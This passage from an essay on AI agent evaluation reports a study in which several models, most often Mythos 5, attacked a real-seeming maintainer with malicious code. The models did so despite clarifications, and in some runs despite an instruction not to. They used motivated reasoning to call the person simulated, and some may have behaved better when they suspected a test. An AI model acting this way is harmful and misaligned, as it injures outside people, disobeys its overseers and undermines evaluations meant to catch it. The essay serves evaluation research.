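In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this when the model was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, an agent's history outgrows what it can process at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the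 real internet. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's commands.

The researchers separately gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

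Mistaken identity is therefore not enough to explain the attack. The explicit instruction stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs, while 16 facts that implied the same thing stopped it in none. However, the results don't show that Mythos 5 was considering the harm as it attacked. Like a linear probe, a direct question can show that information is retrievable from the model, but not that the model uses it to choose its actions. In many attacks, the models may never have considered the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

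Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", drawing whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, its most common bad argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers' projects contain one too. It sometimes also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often as it got further into the task.

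This fits their explanation, but in this scenario "simulated" was always both the false answer and the convenient one. Bad arguments for a true conclusion are also easier to overlook. A useful control would reverse the incentive, with a task that the model may complete only if the person is real. If the model then found weak reasons to call a simulated person real, its bias would be towards whichever answer let it complete the task. If it still favoured "simulated", it might just be too quick to suspect a simulation.

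Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted at odds with their answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models. An evaluator who asks one question in one form may therefore misjudge what a model can recognise.

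Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reason it gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
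| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it couldn't get further, an easier target or a more capable version of the model could raise its rate. As with the two foragers that ate at the same steps, the difference would appear only when conditions changed. The evidence for these reasons comes from the models' own reasoning, so evaluators should also test the explanations, for example by removing the obstacles.

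### Does the agent follow its stated plan?

Language-model agents often write a plan at the start of a task, but they can then choose their actions in some other way. The plan may therefore be no better as evidence than an answer to an evaluator's question, even though the agent is supposed to use it.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a plan affects the computation that follows it. Their main agent used the language model Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Before its second action, they told the agent to list the steps it would take. Later, they replayed the same actions and observations with this request and the resulting plan removed. Just before each action, they compared the model's activations in the two versions:

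contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

Here h_A is the activation vector with the plan in the history, and h_B is the vector without it. The contrast is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers, it fell about fourfold, from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. The fall was similar in a smaller Llama model.

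This result could arise even if the agent remembered its plan after the first step. Suppose the plan is to take an apple from the counter, heat it and put it in the fridge. The agent's first thought might be "I'll take the apple so that I can heat it". By the second action, both versions of the history contain that thought, so the version meant to lack the plan includes part of it. The versions also differ in length and structure. At the first action, only one history ends with a plan, which could change the activations whatever the plan contains. Mehta and Datta acknowledge these problems, and found that the contrast grew over time in another model, Qwen3.

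A separate experiment shortened the agent's history. The agent completed 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only its basic instructions and the four latest messages. When it also kept the plan, it completed 20.7%. With 150 runs in each condition, the difference between the last two figures is too small to distinguish from chance. The agent evidently needed other parts of its history, such as what it had already seen and done. The plan may still be useful alongside that information, because a list of steps is of little help to an agent that can't tell which ones it has finished.

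These experiments keep or remove a whole plan without changing its content. A more direct test would rewrite part of the plan, as researchers did in Sokoban. If an agent's written plan is to fetch a mug from the cupboard and there is an equally good mug on the table, the evaluator could change "cupboard" to "table" and see where the agent goes. Evaluators will have more need of such tests if written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what models do. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it may, because a model's invalid reasoning can make a harmful action look benign.

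### Can AI agents do the analysis?

Skilled people take a long time to find out how an agent works, so it would help if AI could do some of the work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested this on the Sokoban research. Their system, Station, is a simulated research community in which six AI agents choose their own projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave the six a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether such agents form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. The six had no internet access and could not see the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts for scoring.

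Over three runs, Station's agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. Other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Station's agents were best at finding suitable probes. They did less well at using the probed concepts to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they missed the finding that it plans from both ends of a route.

Bush and colleagues published their paper before the companies released these language models, so the agents may have remembered some of it from training. But the weaker systems used the same models and recovered far less, which suggests that memory alone wasn't enough to recover most of the findings. The organisation of the work clearly mattered. Station has a supervisor that discourages agents from abandoning a project early, and regular pauses in which they reconsider the project's value. Without these two features, recovery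 fell to 57.9%, and the findings on interventions dropped markedly.

The score also measures agreement with one human paper, so agents get no credit for discoveries that are not in it. To check for these, Du and Chung asked one of the original authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, because those proposals focused on minor details.

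For now, this makes AI agents more useful for starting an analysis than for drawing its conclusions. They can try many probes, but people still need to check that the analysis includes the right intervention. A successful probe is easier to produce than evidence from an intervention and, as the ForageWorld decoder showed, easier to misread.

Evaluators already rely on automation. In the Mythos 5 study, another Anthropic model, Opus 5, ran the simulations and classified all the responses. The study also tested Opus 5, so an independent check on a sample of its classifications would be especially valuable.

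### Three objections

Methods that work on small networks may not work on large ones. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 of the DRC's channels, but Llama-3.1-70B has about 655,000 numbers for each position in the text, with 8,192 in each of its 80 layers. Researchers could also use the DRC's board-shaped memory to work out where to look for a plan, while an agent writing software has no obvious equivalent of a box direction. Outside evaluators often can't see a model's activations at all.

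Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that their methods need only an internal state that changes over time, and suggest applying them to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They have not yet shown that this works. The logic of the experiments seems more likely to carry over than the particular probes. For example, a replay with changed facts requires only the ability to restart an agent from an edited history, not access to its activations. However, Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning, which they call crucial to their investigation.

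Cost is a more practical objection. The replays took 225 runs for each of ten models, not counting the direct questions. Even running a benchmark just to get a score can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's standard run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. Starting a replay just before the important decision avoids much of the cost of repeating the whole task. UK AISI has also released tools that help evaluators follow long records of an agent's work and stop testing once an estimate is precise enough. Evaluators could reserve the most detailed analysis for behaviour that is dangerous or hard to explain.

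The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which is not a concern with a Sokoban agent. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less and raised this possibility much more often. They may have become better behaved or just better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis.

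Bad behaviour in a suspected test is still evidence, because models also describe real situations as simulated, as Mythos 5 did during the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as fake. Good behaviour in a suspected test is much weaker evidence because, like the success of agents with misgeneralised goals, it may not last once conditions change. Researchers with access to a model's activations could try to suppress its representation of being tested and see whether it attacks more often. Random changes of equal size to the activations would serve as a control, as in the Sokoban experiments.

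### What to record besides the score

- The test setup, including the harness, the reasoning effort and any limit on computing, since one model scored both 70.3% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.
- Results over repeated tries and close variants, since models that got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single try averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistent.
- How far the agent got and why it stopped, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% but gave different main reasons for stopping.
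- What the agent does after a relevant fact changes, alongside its answers to direct questions, since Mythos 5's answers changed after about four clarifications and its attacks continued after 16.
- Whether changing a stated plan changes the agent's actions, since keeping the plan did not rescue the ALFWorld agents that had lost the rest of their history.
- Any sign that the agent suspected a test, since this could explain why newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5.
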